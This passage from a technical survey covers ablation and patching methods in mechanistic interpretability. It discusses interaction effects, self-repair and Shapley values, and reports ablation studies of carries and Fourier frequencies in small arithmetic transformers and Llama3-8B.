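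For neurons, a researcher can estimate the rate by exactly patching a random sample of the rejected ones. Suppose a screen keeps 2,000 neurons in each of layers 16 to 31 of Llama3-8B and rejects the other 197,000 across those layers. Suppose also that 3,400 of the kept neurons have an effect above 0.1 logits under exact patching.

| Sample of rejected neurons | Number above 0.1 logits | Estimated number missed | False-negative rate |
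|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | at most 590 | at most 15% |
| 1,000 | 2 | about 390 (50 to 1,400) | about 10% (1% to 30%) |
| 3,300 | 0 | at most 180 | at most 5% |

The limits and ranges are at 95% confidence. The false-negative rate is the number missed divided by the total of those missed and the 3,400 found. Sampling more heavily just below the cut-off makes the estimate more precise if the researcher weights the results to match.

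The exact tests have sampling error too, so every hit needs a second measurement on new prompts.

Kramár and colleagues propose a check that needs less compute. It patches random subsets of components and compares runs where a given component is patched with runs where it is not. This gives an upper limit on the largest effect the screen missed. The check assumes that effects are roughly additive, so it can fail when one component can compensate for another.

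Neither check puts a bound on the combined effect of the rejected neurons. Suppose the exact effects in a sample of 1,000 neurons have a standard deviation of 0.005 logits, so that no single neuron matters. The standard error of their mean is about 0.00016 logits. Multiplying by 197,000 neurons gives an uncertainty of about 31 logits in the sum, which is several times the lead of most answers. The researcher has to ablate the rejected neurons together to measure their combined effect.

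## Removing components one at a time and together

To learn how a set of components shares its combined effect, a researcher has to remove the members both separately and together.

### Four runs for two components

Let $LD$ be the intact model's logit difference, $LD_A$ and $LD_B$ its value after removing component A or component B, and $LD_{AB}$ its value after removing both. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

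$$I(A,B) = (LD - LD_{AB}) - (LD - LD_A) - (LD - LD_B) = LD_A + LD_B - LD - LD_{AB}$$

This also equals the effect of removing B when A is already gone, minus the effect of removing B alone.

Suppose that A and B together produce a logit difference of 4.

| How A and B produce the 4 logits | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Effect of removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
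| Each adds 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| The model needs both | 4 | 4 | 4 | -4 |

Suppose a model loses 4 logits when components A and B are both removed. If either component is enough on its own, removing just one has no effect, so a ranking by single removals puts both at the bottom, among components that do nothing. If the model needs both, removing either one loses all 4 logits, so the single effects add up to 8, twice the effect of removing both together.

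Now suppose that 40 components add 0.1 logits each. Removing any one of them subtracts 0.1, every pair has an interaction of 0, and removing all 40 subtracts 4. With a standard deviation of 0.5 logits over 100 prompts, none of these scores would reach the corrected threshold of 0.20 for 1,024 heads. The joint effect is much easier to detect. If the 40 effects varied independently, its standard deviation would be 3.2 logits, and 4 logits would still be more than 12 standard errors from zero.

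Removing components in pairs can still miss an effect. If any one of three components can supply the 4 logits, removing one or two of them changes nothing. The pairwise interactions are then all zero, and only removing all three components reveals the effect.

Papers also use different names for the same sign. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, uses this formula but calls a negative interaction redundancy, because the two effects overlap. In its clearest case, the separate effects of removing attention heads and a set of MLP components add up to about 7.6, while the joint effect is about 5.8. That pattern fits components that depend on each other at least as well as it fits components that can replace each other. The study sensibly relies on the difference rather than on its ratio to the summed single effects. The ratio is unstable, and it is undefined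 when either component alone is enough, because the sum is then zero.

This kind of dependence is common in GPT-2's name task. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) tested 36 pairs of heads in which one head uses positional information from the other. All 36 interactions were negative, ranging from -0.004 to -0.503, with confidence intervals that excluded zero.

Two components can seem to interact when we measure accuracy, even if their effects on the logits simply add. Suppose the correct answer, 158, leads by 3 logits, with components A and B each contributing 2 and the rest of the model subtracting 1. Removing either component leaves a lead of 1, so the model still answers correctly, but removing both puts 158 behind by 1, so it answers incorrectly. Judged by accuracy alone, A and B would look like backups for each other.

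### Self-repair

In the table above, A and B each behave the same whether or not the other is present. In a real model, removing A can change what later components write. When this change partly makes up for the removal, researchers call it self-repair. They first described it in GPT-2 small, where backup heads copied the right name after the usual heads were ablated.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how later layers compensate for an ablated layer in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B, using 1,209 factual prompts. They resampled one attention layer's output and compared every later layer's direct contribution before and after. In their examples, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer after an earlier layer was ablated, and late MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, these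 two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logits.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies single heads instead of whole layers, and general text instead of facts. It measures self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If removing a head that adds 0.5 logits lowers the correct token's logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. In Pythia-1B, many heads showed partial self-repair on average over a million tokens. The amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

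Some of this repair involves no other head or MLP layer. The final normalisation divides the stream by its size $S$, and removing a head usually makes the stream smaller. If the size becomes $S'$ and nothing else changes, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DLA}$$

where $\Delta\text{DLA}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution at the original scale. With a logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a direct loss of 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21. More than half of the loss disappears because the other contributions are divided by a smaller number. For a logit difference of 6, the change would be 0.12 - 0.51 = -0.39, so the logit difference is less sensitive to this effect than a single logit is.

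Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution, although they regard the figure as rough. The offset also depends on the type of ablation, so some self-repair is a by-product of the test. For one head in Pythia-160M, the residual stream shrank on 91% of the tested tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

The rest can come from a backup, which starts to help when the first component is removed, or from a counterweight, which opposes the first component in the intact model and stops when that component is removed. Suppose that A directly adds 3 logits and B is either its backup or its counterweight.

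| | B is a backup | B is a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| B's contribution while A is present | 0 | -2.1 |
| B's contribution after A's removal | +2.1 | 0 |
| Effect of removing A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Effect of removing B | 0 | -2.1 |
| Effect of removing both | 3 | 0.9 |
| Interaction | +2.1 | +2.1 |

The self-repair, the interaction and the effect of removing A are the same in both columns. Only the runs that remove B, alone or with A, distinguish the two mechanisms.

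Later work suggests that counterweights are common. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposition is already present in the intact model, and finds that all seven heads that fit its account in the name task are counterweights. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that even without ablation, a layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote in five of seven model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, this happened especially often at numbers, dates and punctuation. They counted these reversals in long prose answers, so the rate in bare sums may differ.

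A component can also switch from hindering the answer to helping it when other components are removed. In the name task, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports a head whose effect was -0.36 in the intact model and +0.24 after the main heads were ablated.

### A circuit for adding three numbers

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) worked out by hand what ten components of Llama3-8B do on arithmetic prompts of the form A + B + C, as a reference for judging AI agents. They started from the circuit that Mamidanna and colleagues had found and tested each component on 99 prompts that the model answers correctly.

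Five of the ten components are heads in layers 15 and 16 that carry operands to the last position. Zeroing the main head for A cut accuracy to 19.2%, and zeroing the main head for B cut it to 37.4%. Zeroing L15H3, the main head for C, cut it only to 74.7%, because C also reaches the last position by other routes.

| Heads zeroed | Correct answers out of 99 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100% |
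| L15H3 | 74 | 74.7% |
| L15H31 | 97 | 98.0% |
| L15H3 and L15H31 | 41 | 41.4% |
| L15H3, L15H31 and L16H1 | 12 | 12.1% |

The effects of removing L15H3 and L15H31 separately add up to 27.3 points, but removing them together has an effect of 58.6 points, an interaction of +31.3 points. A ranking by single removals would have placed L15H31 among the heads that hardly matter.

Additive effects could produce such an interaction because accuracy has a threshold, but the effect on the logits also changed. When Khan and colleagues patched L15H31 with its output from a prompt with a different C, the logit of that prompt's answer rose by 0.221 in the intact model and by 0.762 with L15H3 suppressed. L15H31 cannot have adjusted its output to the loss of L15H3, because heads in the same layer run in parallel. L15H31 probably carries C in every run, and its copy matters more when L15H3's copy is missing.

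For the other five components, which act later, Khan and colleagues compared a logit-lens reading of each component's output with the effect of removing that component.

| Component | How often the answer ranks near the top of its output | Accuracy after removal | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 20 | 5.1% (top 5) | 73.7% | Builds features that later layers use |
| MLP 29 | 39.4% (top 5) | 100% | Answer-related but redundant |
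| MLP 31 | 56.6% (top 5) | 99.0% | Answer-related but redundant |
| Head L26H3 | 39.4% (top 3) | 100% | Not necessary |
| Head L28H18 | 45.5% (top 3) | 100% | Redundant |

MLP 20 matters even though its output contains neither a readable answer nor a readable partial sum. The output is nearly orthogonal to the answer's direction, with a cosine of 0.036. Patching in the output from a prompt that differed in A, B or C changed the model's answer to that prompt's answer in 24–27% of cases for each operand. Zeroing the layer lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. A gentler ablation modelled on CAMA still lowered it by 19.2 points, so the unfamiliar zero vector explains at most part of the drop.

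MLP 31 is probably not redundant, because it is the last layer of the model and no later component can replace its output. It mostly promotes numbers that are relevant to the problem. It adds 15.67 logits to the answer on average, but it also adds 14.57 to A + B and about 15 to each operand. The answer already leads these numbers before MLP 31 and gains only 1.1 logits over A + B from it, which explains why removing the layer changed just one answer in 99.

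MLP 29 is more selective for the answer, adding 8.35 logits to it and close to zero to the operands and partial sums. Patching it raised the other prompt's answer by about 1.3 logits but never changed the model's answer. This could mean that MLP 29 is redundant, or that its contribution is real but too small to change which answer ranks first. Accuracy cannot distinguish these explanations, but measuring the logit difference after removing MLP 29 alone, and then together with other late layers, would do so.

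The two heads pay little attention to the operands. L26H3 places 58.7% of its attention on the beginning-of-sequence token and 2.7% on the three operands together. For L28H18, the shares are 44.5% and 10.2%. Much of the rest of L28H18's attention goes to tokens such as "=". The answer is already forming at those tokens by that depth, so the head may just be repeating it.

Answer-like outputs also misled the AI agent based on Gemini-3.1-Pro, which often took them as evidence of a causal role and described only one of the ten components correctly. The agent based on Claude-Sonnet-4.6 described eight correctly.

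### Overlap in a copying circuit

How effects combine also depends on how a researcher divides the set of components. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) provides data on this, though for copying rather than arithmetic. Wang measured how closely the directions one component writes match those another reads, then used this measure to group the attention heads of GPT-2 small. One group of 30 heads contains all five of the model's main induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

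The test prompt is a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model that can copy predicts the second block much better than the first, and Wang measured how much of this advantage mean ablation removed.

| Heads removed | Copying advantage lost |
|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% |
| L4H11 | 1.9% |
| The other 24 heads in the group | 13.5% |
| L4H11 and the other 24 | 72.9% |
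| All 30 | 94.7% |
| 30 random heads, matched by layer (median of five sets) | 1.9% |

L4H11 attends to the previous token and feeds the induction heads. Removing it causes a 1.9% loss, and removing the other 24 heads causes a 13.5% loss. Removing them all together causes a 72.9% loss, which exceeds the sum of the separate losses by 57.5 points, so the interaction is +57.5. Apparently, either L4H11 or some of the 24 can provide most of what copying requires. The interaction between these 25 heads and the five induction heads is -39.0 points, as expected if the induction heads depend on the 25. However, much of that negative value arises because a loss can hardly exceed 100%.

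Wang interprets the non-additive effects as a sign of redundancy, which fits the positive interaction but not the negative one. The 13.5% figure is also weak evidence about the 24 heads on their own, since one of five matched random sets destroyed 36.1%.

### Choosing which sets to remove

The 1,024 heads of Llama3-8B form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples, so nobody can test every combination.

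To plot a cumulative removal curve, the researcher ranks the components, removes them one by one from the top without restoring any, and records the logit difference after each removal. A second series starts from the bottom of the ranking. If removing the 600 lowest-ranked heads leaves the logit difference unchanged, those heads have no joint effect on it for these prompts, at least while the others are present.

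The bottom-up curve also differs across the three 4-logit cases. Removing forty components worth 0.1 each produces a steady slope. If either of two components is enough, the curve stays flat when the first is removed and drops by 4 when the second is removed. If both are required, their high individual scores place them at the top of the ranking, and the curve drops by the full 4 when the first of them is removed. A sudden drop is not due only to the component just removed. Repeating the series with the low scorers in a shuffled order shows which earlier removals the drop depends on.

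Wang ranked GPT-2 neurons by how closely they were linked to the induction heads and removed them from the top down. Removing the first 100, 300 and 1,000 destroyed 0.6%, 3.4% and 19.5% of the copying advantage. The average loss per neuron was about four times higher for the last 700 than for the first 100, so the neurons may partly compensate for one another's removal, or the ranking may be poor. Each removal size also needs its own control, because in Pythia-160m removing the top 300 neurons destroyed 4.2% of the advantage, while removing one random set of 300 destroyed 17.9%.

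*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) used a similar comparison, again outside arithmetic. Removing heads in order of its ranking changed the output more than removing them in random order. According to the paper, removing redundant elements should have little effect. That is true while a copy remains, but removing every copy should do damage. A harmless removal therefore does not by itself identify redundant components.

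Another approach is to remove the known main components first and then rescore the others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this in GPT-2 small. In the intact model, single ablation ranked a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, barely better than chance. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew after the removal raised this to 94%. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found no such growth for three heads usually listed as backups, so the result may depend on the ablation method or the measure.

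This approach must start from a main component, which single scores may not identify. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examined ten heads in the same task and found three that contributed in pairs but that patching one head at a time almost missed. Two of the three are among the heads that copy the name to the output.

Removing whole layers leaves fewer combinations to test. Llama3-8B has 32 layers, which make only 496 pairs. But removing two layers at a time would not be enough in cases like Phi-4's sign, which is written by about 15 layers. Within a layer, a researcher can remove neurons that share a function together, as with the arithmetic neurons that act in groups.

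Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a component's contribution over all the sets it could join. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ components and $v(S)$ is the logit difference when only the components in $S$ are intact, then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Shapley values always add up to the total effect. Each of the 40 weak components gets 0.1. Components A and B get 2 each, whether either one is enough or both are necessary. Shapley values therefore correct the scores of 0 and the scores of 4, but they don't distinguish the two cases.

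Testing every subset of components takes a lot of computation. Ten heads have 1,024 subsets, 40 have about a trillion, and 1,024 have about $10^{308}$. The usual shortcut is to restore the components in random order and average how much each one adds. Suppose either of two components, A and B, is enough to restore 4 logits. A then adds 4 logits if it comes before B and 0 otherwise, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 2 logits. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 1,600 random orders, or about 1.6 million runs for 1,024 heads. That is roughly 16 times as many runs as patching each head alone on 100 prompts.

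### Why large removals lose specificity

Most of the sets in a Shapley calculation leave the model badly damaged, as does any large joint removal. As the set grows, it includes more components that the model needs for all text, and the replacement values do more damage through spoofing. Eventually the model fails at the task whichever components the researcher chose.

Wang's results show this in models other than GPT-2 small. In GPT-2-large, the copying group contained 184 of the 720 heads. Removing the group eliminated all of the copying advantage, but it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of more than 100. Removing random sets of the same size eliminated 20–24% of the advantage.

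In GPT-Neo, another small model, removing the group of 32 heads eliminated all of the advantage, but removing random sets matched by layer eliminated 97.1% of it. Removing sets chosen from outside the group without matching layers eliminated 63.5%. Wang rightly does not count this model as evidence for the group.

A large set may also leave too few components for a fair control. The group in Pythia-2.8B had 443 of the 1,024 heads, including more than half of those in 17 layers. The layer-matched controls therefore had to reuse 222 of the group's heads, and removing these controls destroyed 90.5% of the advantage. Removing random sets from outside the group destroyed only 2.9%, so removing 443 heads does not always stop the model from copying. But those sets came from a different mix of layers, so the comparison cannot separate the importance of the heads from that of their layers.

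As with CAMA, a removal is easier to interpret when the model can still add afterwards than when it can't. If a model stops adding after thousands of low-scoring neurons are removed, researchers can remove them in smaller bands, each with a matched control and a check on ordinary text. This can show where the damage begins and whether it is specific to arithmetic.

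## Small transformers trained only on arithmetic

When a pretrained model stops adding after researchers remove a large part of it, it may have lost the calculation or only the ability to write numbers. A small transformer trained only on arithmetic has no other abilities to lose, and researchers know much more about what it should compute. A test of addition modulo 113 can cover all 12,769 ordered pairs of inputs, so it has no sampling error. In longer sums, every carry is known in advance, so researchers can use a proposed algorithm to predict which sums should fail when they remove a component, and often which wrong digit should appear.

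### Sorting failures by digit and carry

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 small transformers, most with two or three layers, to add, subtract or do both. The numbers had 5 to 15 digits, with one token per digit. In tests of a million questions each, 29 of the models made fewer than 10 mistakes.

The models write the answer from the left, which makes carries difficult. To write the first digit of 555 + 448 = 1003, a model must already know that the carry from the units will pass through both of the other columns. Quirke and colleagues propose that the models sort each pair of digits into three classes:

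$$ST = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the pair sums to 8 or less} \\ 1 & \text{if it sums to 10 or more} \\ U & \text{if it sums to 9} \end{cases}$$

A pair in class $U$ carries only if it receives a carry, so it takes its value from the pair to its right. In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens pairs are both $U$ and the units pair has the value 1, so the first digit of the answer is 1.

To test this, they ablated one node (an attention head or MLP layer at one token position) at a time and recorded which answer digits went wrong and how complicated the carries were in the sums that failed. Removing a node that adds one pair of digits should make one digit of the answer wrong, even in sums without carries, while removing a carry node should not affect those sums.

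The table gives results for head 1 in the first layer of a five-digit model, at four token positions.

| Token position | Digit pair the head uses | Answer digits that depend on the head |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Hundreds | The first two |
| 9 | Tens | The first three |
| 10 | Units | The first four |
| 15 | Units | Tens only |

The model computes the carry from the units twice, once at position 10 for the hundreds and above and once at position 15 for the tens. Ablating the head at position 10 therefore leaves the tens digit correct, even though it depends on the same carry.

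The carry from the units reaches the hundreds only if the units sum to 10 or more and the tens sum to exactly 9. With random digits, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.1, so this happens in 4.5% of sums. If ablating the head at position 10 made the model act as though the units never carried, it would get all of these sums wrong and the other 95.5% right.

Predictions like this can also reveal gaps in the proposed algorithm. Quirke and colleagues describe an earlier one-layer model that was about 99% accurate but answered 0901 to 555 + 446, which equals 1001. They explain that it used only the sum of each digit pair and whether that pair carried by itself. This gives 0901 because the tens pair sums to 9 and does not carry by itself. But a model limited to that information would get about 17% of random five-digit sums wrong. An error rate near 1% fits a model that fails only when a carry must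 pass through at least two consecutive digit pairs that sum to 9, which happens in about 1.4% of sums. The one-layer model must therefore have had some way to pass a carry through a single such pair.

### A carry chain in one sum out of 22,000

Suppose a component's only function is to carry a 1 from the units to the first digit of a five-digit sum, through four pairs of digits that each sum to 9. The last row of this table shows how rarely a sum requires this.

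| Pairs summing to 9 that the carry passes | Example | Share of random sums | Accuracy if only these sums fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60000 + 50000 = 110000 | 45% | 55% |
| 1 | 46000 + 55000 = 101000 | 4.5% | 95.5% |
| 2 | 44600 + 55500 = 100100 | 0.45% | 99.55% |
| 3 | 44460 + 55550 = 100010 | 0.045% | 99.955% |
| 4 | 44446 + 55555 = 100001 | 0.0045% | 99.9955% |

Removing the component makes the model fail on all 450,000 sums of the last type but lowers average accuracy by only 0.0045 percentage points. A test of 1,000 random sums would have a 96% chance of containing none of this type. A test would need about 67,000 random sums to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

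Measuring logits doesn't help much. If the removal lowers the correct digit's lead by 12 logits on these sums and changes nothing on the others, the average effect is about 0.0005 logits. In a test of 100 sums chosen from the last row, accuracy falls from 100% to 0% and the average effect is 12 logits.

Quirke and colleagues modified 60% of their training examples to include more of the difficult cases, because long carry chains are rare. However, the frequencies they give overstate how common these chains are. They put the hardest class of five-digit sums, such as 11111 + 88889 = 100000, at about 2%. That is the chance that all five digit pairs sum to 10 or more ($0.45^5 \approx 1.8\%$). In the example, only the units pair sums to 10 or more and the other four pairs sum to 9, a pattern about 400 times rarer. In ten-digit sums, a carry through nine 9s has a probability of less than one in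 a billion, so a million random questions would almost certainly not test it.

### Nodes that matter only as a group

Ablating a single node does not reveal its function if other nodes can do the same thing, even when the test sums are well chosen. Quirke and colleagues found such a case in a six-digit model that both adds and subtracts. They kept only the nodes that single ablations had identified as useful and replaced the outputs of the rest with their averages. Addition retained 89% of its accuracy, but subtraction retained only about 50% when the answer was positive and 37% when it was negative.

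The missing nodes were attention heads in the last layer that deliver the borrow, which is subtraction's equivalent of a carry. Restoring about ten of them brought subtraction back to at least 94% of its original accuracy, whereas restoring random nodes made little difference until about 80 were restored. Patching the heads as a group changed the answer digit as predicted every time, and a control patch with the same borrow never did. Patching any one of the heads did almost nothing.

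In an eight-digit model, a single head delivers the borrow. The same function can therefore score low in one model and high in another, depending on how many heads share it. These results come from one training run per model, so they don't show how often one head handles a function alone or how often several share it.

Quirke and colleagues conclude from addition models of 5 to 13 digits that whole classes of nodes are necessary but no single node is. Yet in an appendix, they describe one head and its MLP layer as both necessary for a carry in a five-digit model. Both statements could be true if the broader comparison used overall accuracy, which hardly changes when a model loses a node needed only for a rare chain of carries.

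A node used for addition may also have other functions. In one model that was initialised with the weights of an addition model, 88% of the 48 inherited nodes were useful for addition, 83% for subtraction with a positive answer and 60% for subtraction with a negative answer. A test that accepted only components specific to addition would reject many of these nodes, even though they do only arithmetic.

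### Removing frequencies instead of heads

The useful units in modular addition turned out to be frequencies. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

They found that the model represents each number $a$ by the sines and cosines of $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. It does this for five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which they call the key frequencies. Each frequency places the numbers around a circle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. With $\theta = w_k a$ and $\phi = w_k b$, the cosine of the combined angle is

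$$\cos(\theta + \phi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\phi - \sin\theta\,\sin\phi$$

The attention and MLP layers compute this and the matching sine. The output weights then give each candidate answer $c$ a logit of roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the strength of each frequency. This formula explains 95% of the variance in the model's logits. At the right answer every cosine equals 1, and at a wrong one they partly cancel. Here are the contributions to the right answer and to the answer that is 8 too high, if every strength is 1.

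| Frequency | Right answer | 8 too high | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 35 | 1 | -0.990 | 1.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.181 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.014 |
| 52 | 1 | -0.418 | 1.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 | 3.605 |

Frequency 14 contributes almost nothing to this logit difference. When the correct answer is compared with the one that is 4 too high, it contributes 2.00, the most any frequency can. A component can therefore score near zero just because the researcher chose a wrong answer that it doesn't help rule out.

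Nanda and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the loss, which takes every wrong answer into account. They removed each of the 56 frequencies from the logits in turn. Removing any key frequency raised the loss considerably, and removing any other did no harm. They also removed larger parts of the computation.

| Change to the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
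| Keep only the ten MLP directions for their sines and cosines | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the model does worse than random guessing, which gives a loss of 4.73. This is strong evidence that the key frequencies are necessary and sufficient. The embeddings also contain a sixth frequency of noticeable size, but later parts of the model hardly use it.

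Keeping only the key frequencies lowers the loss by 70%, but the absolute improvement is tiny, because the model gives the right answer an average probability above 99.9999% both before and after. Measuring such a small loss reliably also requires higher precision than fp32, which rounds numbers just above 1 to steps of about 0.00000012.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) examines small networks that add modulo 31. As a control, it compares keeping or removing the strongest frequencies with doing the same to an equal number of random ones, using 20 random draws per network. It concludes that the networks rely on a small set of frequencies.

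The result doesn't extend to every operation. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), keeping only the key frequencies gave a loss of 0.00000005 for modular addition but 0.714 for modular subtraction, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 49% for the right answer. Removing several other frequencies one at a time also raised the loss for subtraction, but the threshold for counting an increase was only 0.000000001, which is far too small to trust without a check for rounding. Rounding cannot explain the effect of removing everything outside the key frequencies at once, so those parts clearly matter together.

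Removing frequencies can also show a mechanism forming before the model's accuracy improves. In the main model of Nanda and colleagues, the loss on new problems barely changed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 of training, and the model still failed nearly all of them. As the circuit formed over this period, the loss with only the key frequencies began to fall, and removing those frequencies increasingly hurt performance on the training problems.

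### Many weak frequencies or four strong ones

Modular multiplication seemed to need every frequency, with each contributing a small share. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that it only seemed this way because the numbers were listed in the wrong order.

Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 from $3^0$ to $3^5$ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every nonzero number is a power of 3. Multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, their product is $3^5$, which is 5. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm, and a model that uses it can multiply with the same circular method that works for addition.

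Suppose an embedding contains a wave that is +1 for even exponents and -1 for odd ones. With the rows listed in order of exponent, the values are +, -, +, -, +, -, which is a single frequency. Listing the same rows in ordinary order, from 1 to 6, gives +, +, -, +, -, -. The embedding is unchanged, but a Fourier transform now divides the wave's energy between three frequencies, with shares of 22%, 67% and 11%.

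Nguyen trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 113 and analysed it in both orders. The Gini coefficient in the table is 0 if every frequency has the same size and approaches 1 if a few are much larger than the rest.

| Measure | Ordinary order | Order of exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Frequencies above five times the median | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

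The pattern held for ten primes, with 4 to 7 strong frequencies each. For the prime 113, it held for about 80% of the training seeds that Nguyen tried.

These numbers measure the size of each frequency, and Nguyen does not report ablating any of them. If a wave's energy is spread evenly over 56 ordinary frequencies, removing one takes away less than 2% of that energy. A researcher who ablated them one at a time would find 56 small effects and might conclude that the model has no clear mechanism. Removing the four frequencies found in exponent order would be the natural test of Nguyen's account.

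### Matching examples before patching a carry

Patching can also give a misleadingly low score if the source example differs from the target in more than the quantity being tested. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, found a case of this in a 4.8-million-parameter model that multiplies two four-digit numbers. The best of their three main training runs reached 89% accuracy with spaces between the digits, compared with 1% in a single run without spaces.

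Each digit of the answer depends on a column sum $S$, which adds the relevant products of digits, and on the carry $\gamma$ from the column to its right:

$$d = (S + \gamma) \bmod 10$$

Suppose the target example has a column sum of 42 and a carry of 10, so its digit is 2. Patching in a carry of 5 from a source example should change the digit to 7. If the source also has a column sum of 42, its digit is 7 and the test works. If the source has a column sum of 38, its digit is 3. A patch that transfers everything at that position may then produce a 3, which the test counts as a failure to transfer the carry.

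Satariyan and colleagues paired each target with the source whose column sum was closest to its own, and the sums matched exactly in 90–96% of cases. Patching every layer for column 4, counting from 0 at the units, produced the predicted digit 85–95% of the time. Patching in the average of an unmatched group of sources did so only about 10% of the time, the chance rate for ten digits. The first patch came from a single matched example and the second from an unmatched average, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of matching from that of averaging. Patching from single unmatched examples would separate them.

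The success rate of 85–95% does not show where the model holds the carry, because the patches included the last layer, whose output at that position determines the digit whatever the earlier layers did. For column 3, Satariyan and colleagues also patched one layer at a time at the space before the digit. Patching after the third, fourth and fifth of the six layers produced the predicted digit in 46%, 67% and 84% of cases, so that position holds usable information about the carry before the last layer.

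In column 4, the same patch had no effect after the fourth layer and worked 15% of the time after the fifth. A patch at the space before the neighbouring digit worked 36–39% of the time after the third and fourth layers. The carry seems to form at that space first and then move. Patching both positions together would show whether their separate scores are low because each holds part of the information.

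When source and target are matched to have the same column sum $S$, it is unclear whether a successful patch transferred the carry $\gamma$ or the finished total $S + \gamma$. Satariyan and colleagues suggest using pairs whose column sums differ in their last digit, because the two explanations then predict different answers.

Patching can produce false discoveries even when every carry is known. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me about the gap*, a 2026 forum post, describes a 599,296-parameter model that adds three-digit numbers. Simple classifiers could read the answer digits perfectly from the model's activations, but some candidate mechanisms chosen by patching failed when tested on untouched data. This is only a self-reported example, and the post gives no counts.

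### The same task with a different MLP layer

Two models can solve a task perfectly and still respond very differently to the same ablation. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained one-layer transformers to add 7 to any number from 0 to 999. They compared an ordinary MLP layer with a mixture of experts, which divides the layer into four smaller ones and sends each token through only one. The table gives the share of answer digits that remained correct after ablation, averaged over five training runs. All the models scored 100% before ablation.

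| MLP layer | MLP set to zero | Attention set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.9% | 32.3% |
| Ordinary, as narrow as one expert | 23.7% | 19.8% |
| Four experts, learned assignment | 44.3% | 16.8% |
| Four experts, random fixed assignment | 49.1% | 15.8% |

The answer has four digits, and the first is 0 for 993 of the 1,000 inputs. A model that always wrote 0000 would get 99.3% of the first digits and 10% of the others right, for an average of 32.3%. The ordinary model also scores 32.3% without attention, so its score is no evidence that it is still calculating. The expert model's 44.3% is more meaningful, because it got 38–56% right at every digit position.

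Smithline and Mascioli conclude that giving each token a smaller MLP layer shifts work to attention. Narrowing the ordinary layer accounts for about 12 points of the difference, and they attribute the other 21 to dividing the layer into experts. They found no sign that learning how to assign tokens to experts matters, but with five runs each, the 95% interval for the difference between learned and random assignment is roughly -12 to 21 points, so a sizeable effect is still possible.

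They also tested a gated MLP layer, which multiplies two sets of neuron activations together. The model scored 9.7% without this layer, close to its score without the ordinary layer. On addition modulo 113, the gated layer's neurons were much less clearly tuned to single frequencies, with an average concentration of 0.17 compared with 0.34 in the ordinary layer. The model was still about 100% accurate, and the frequencies reappeared in combinations of neurons. As in Nguyen's multiplication model, the structure was spread across the units a researcher would normally examine.

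### Applying these tests to pretrained models

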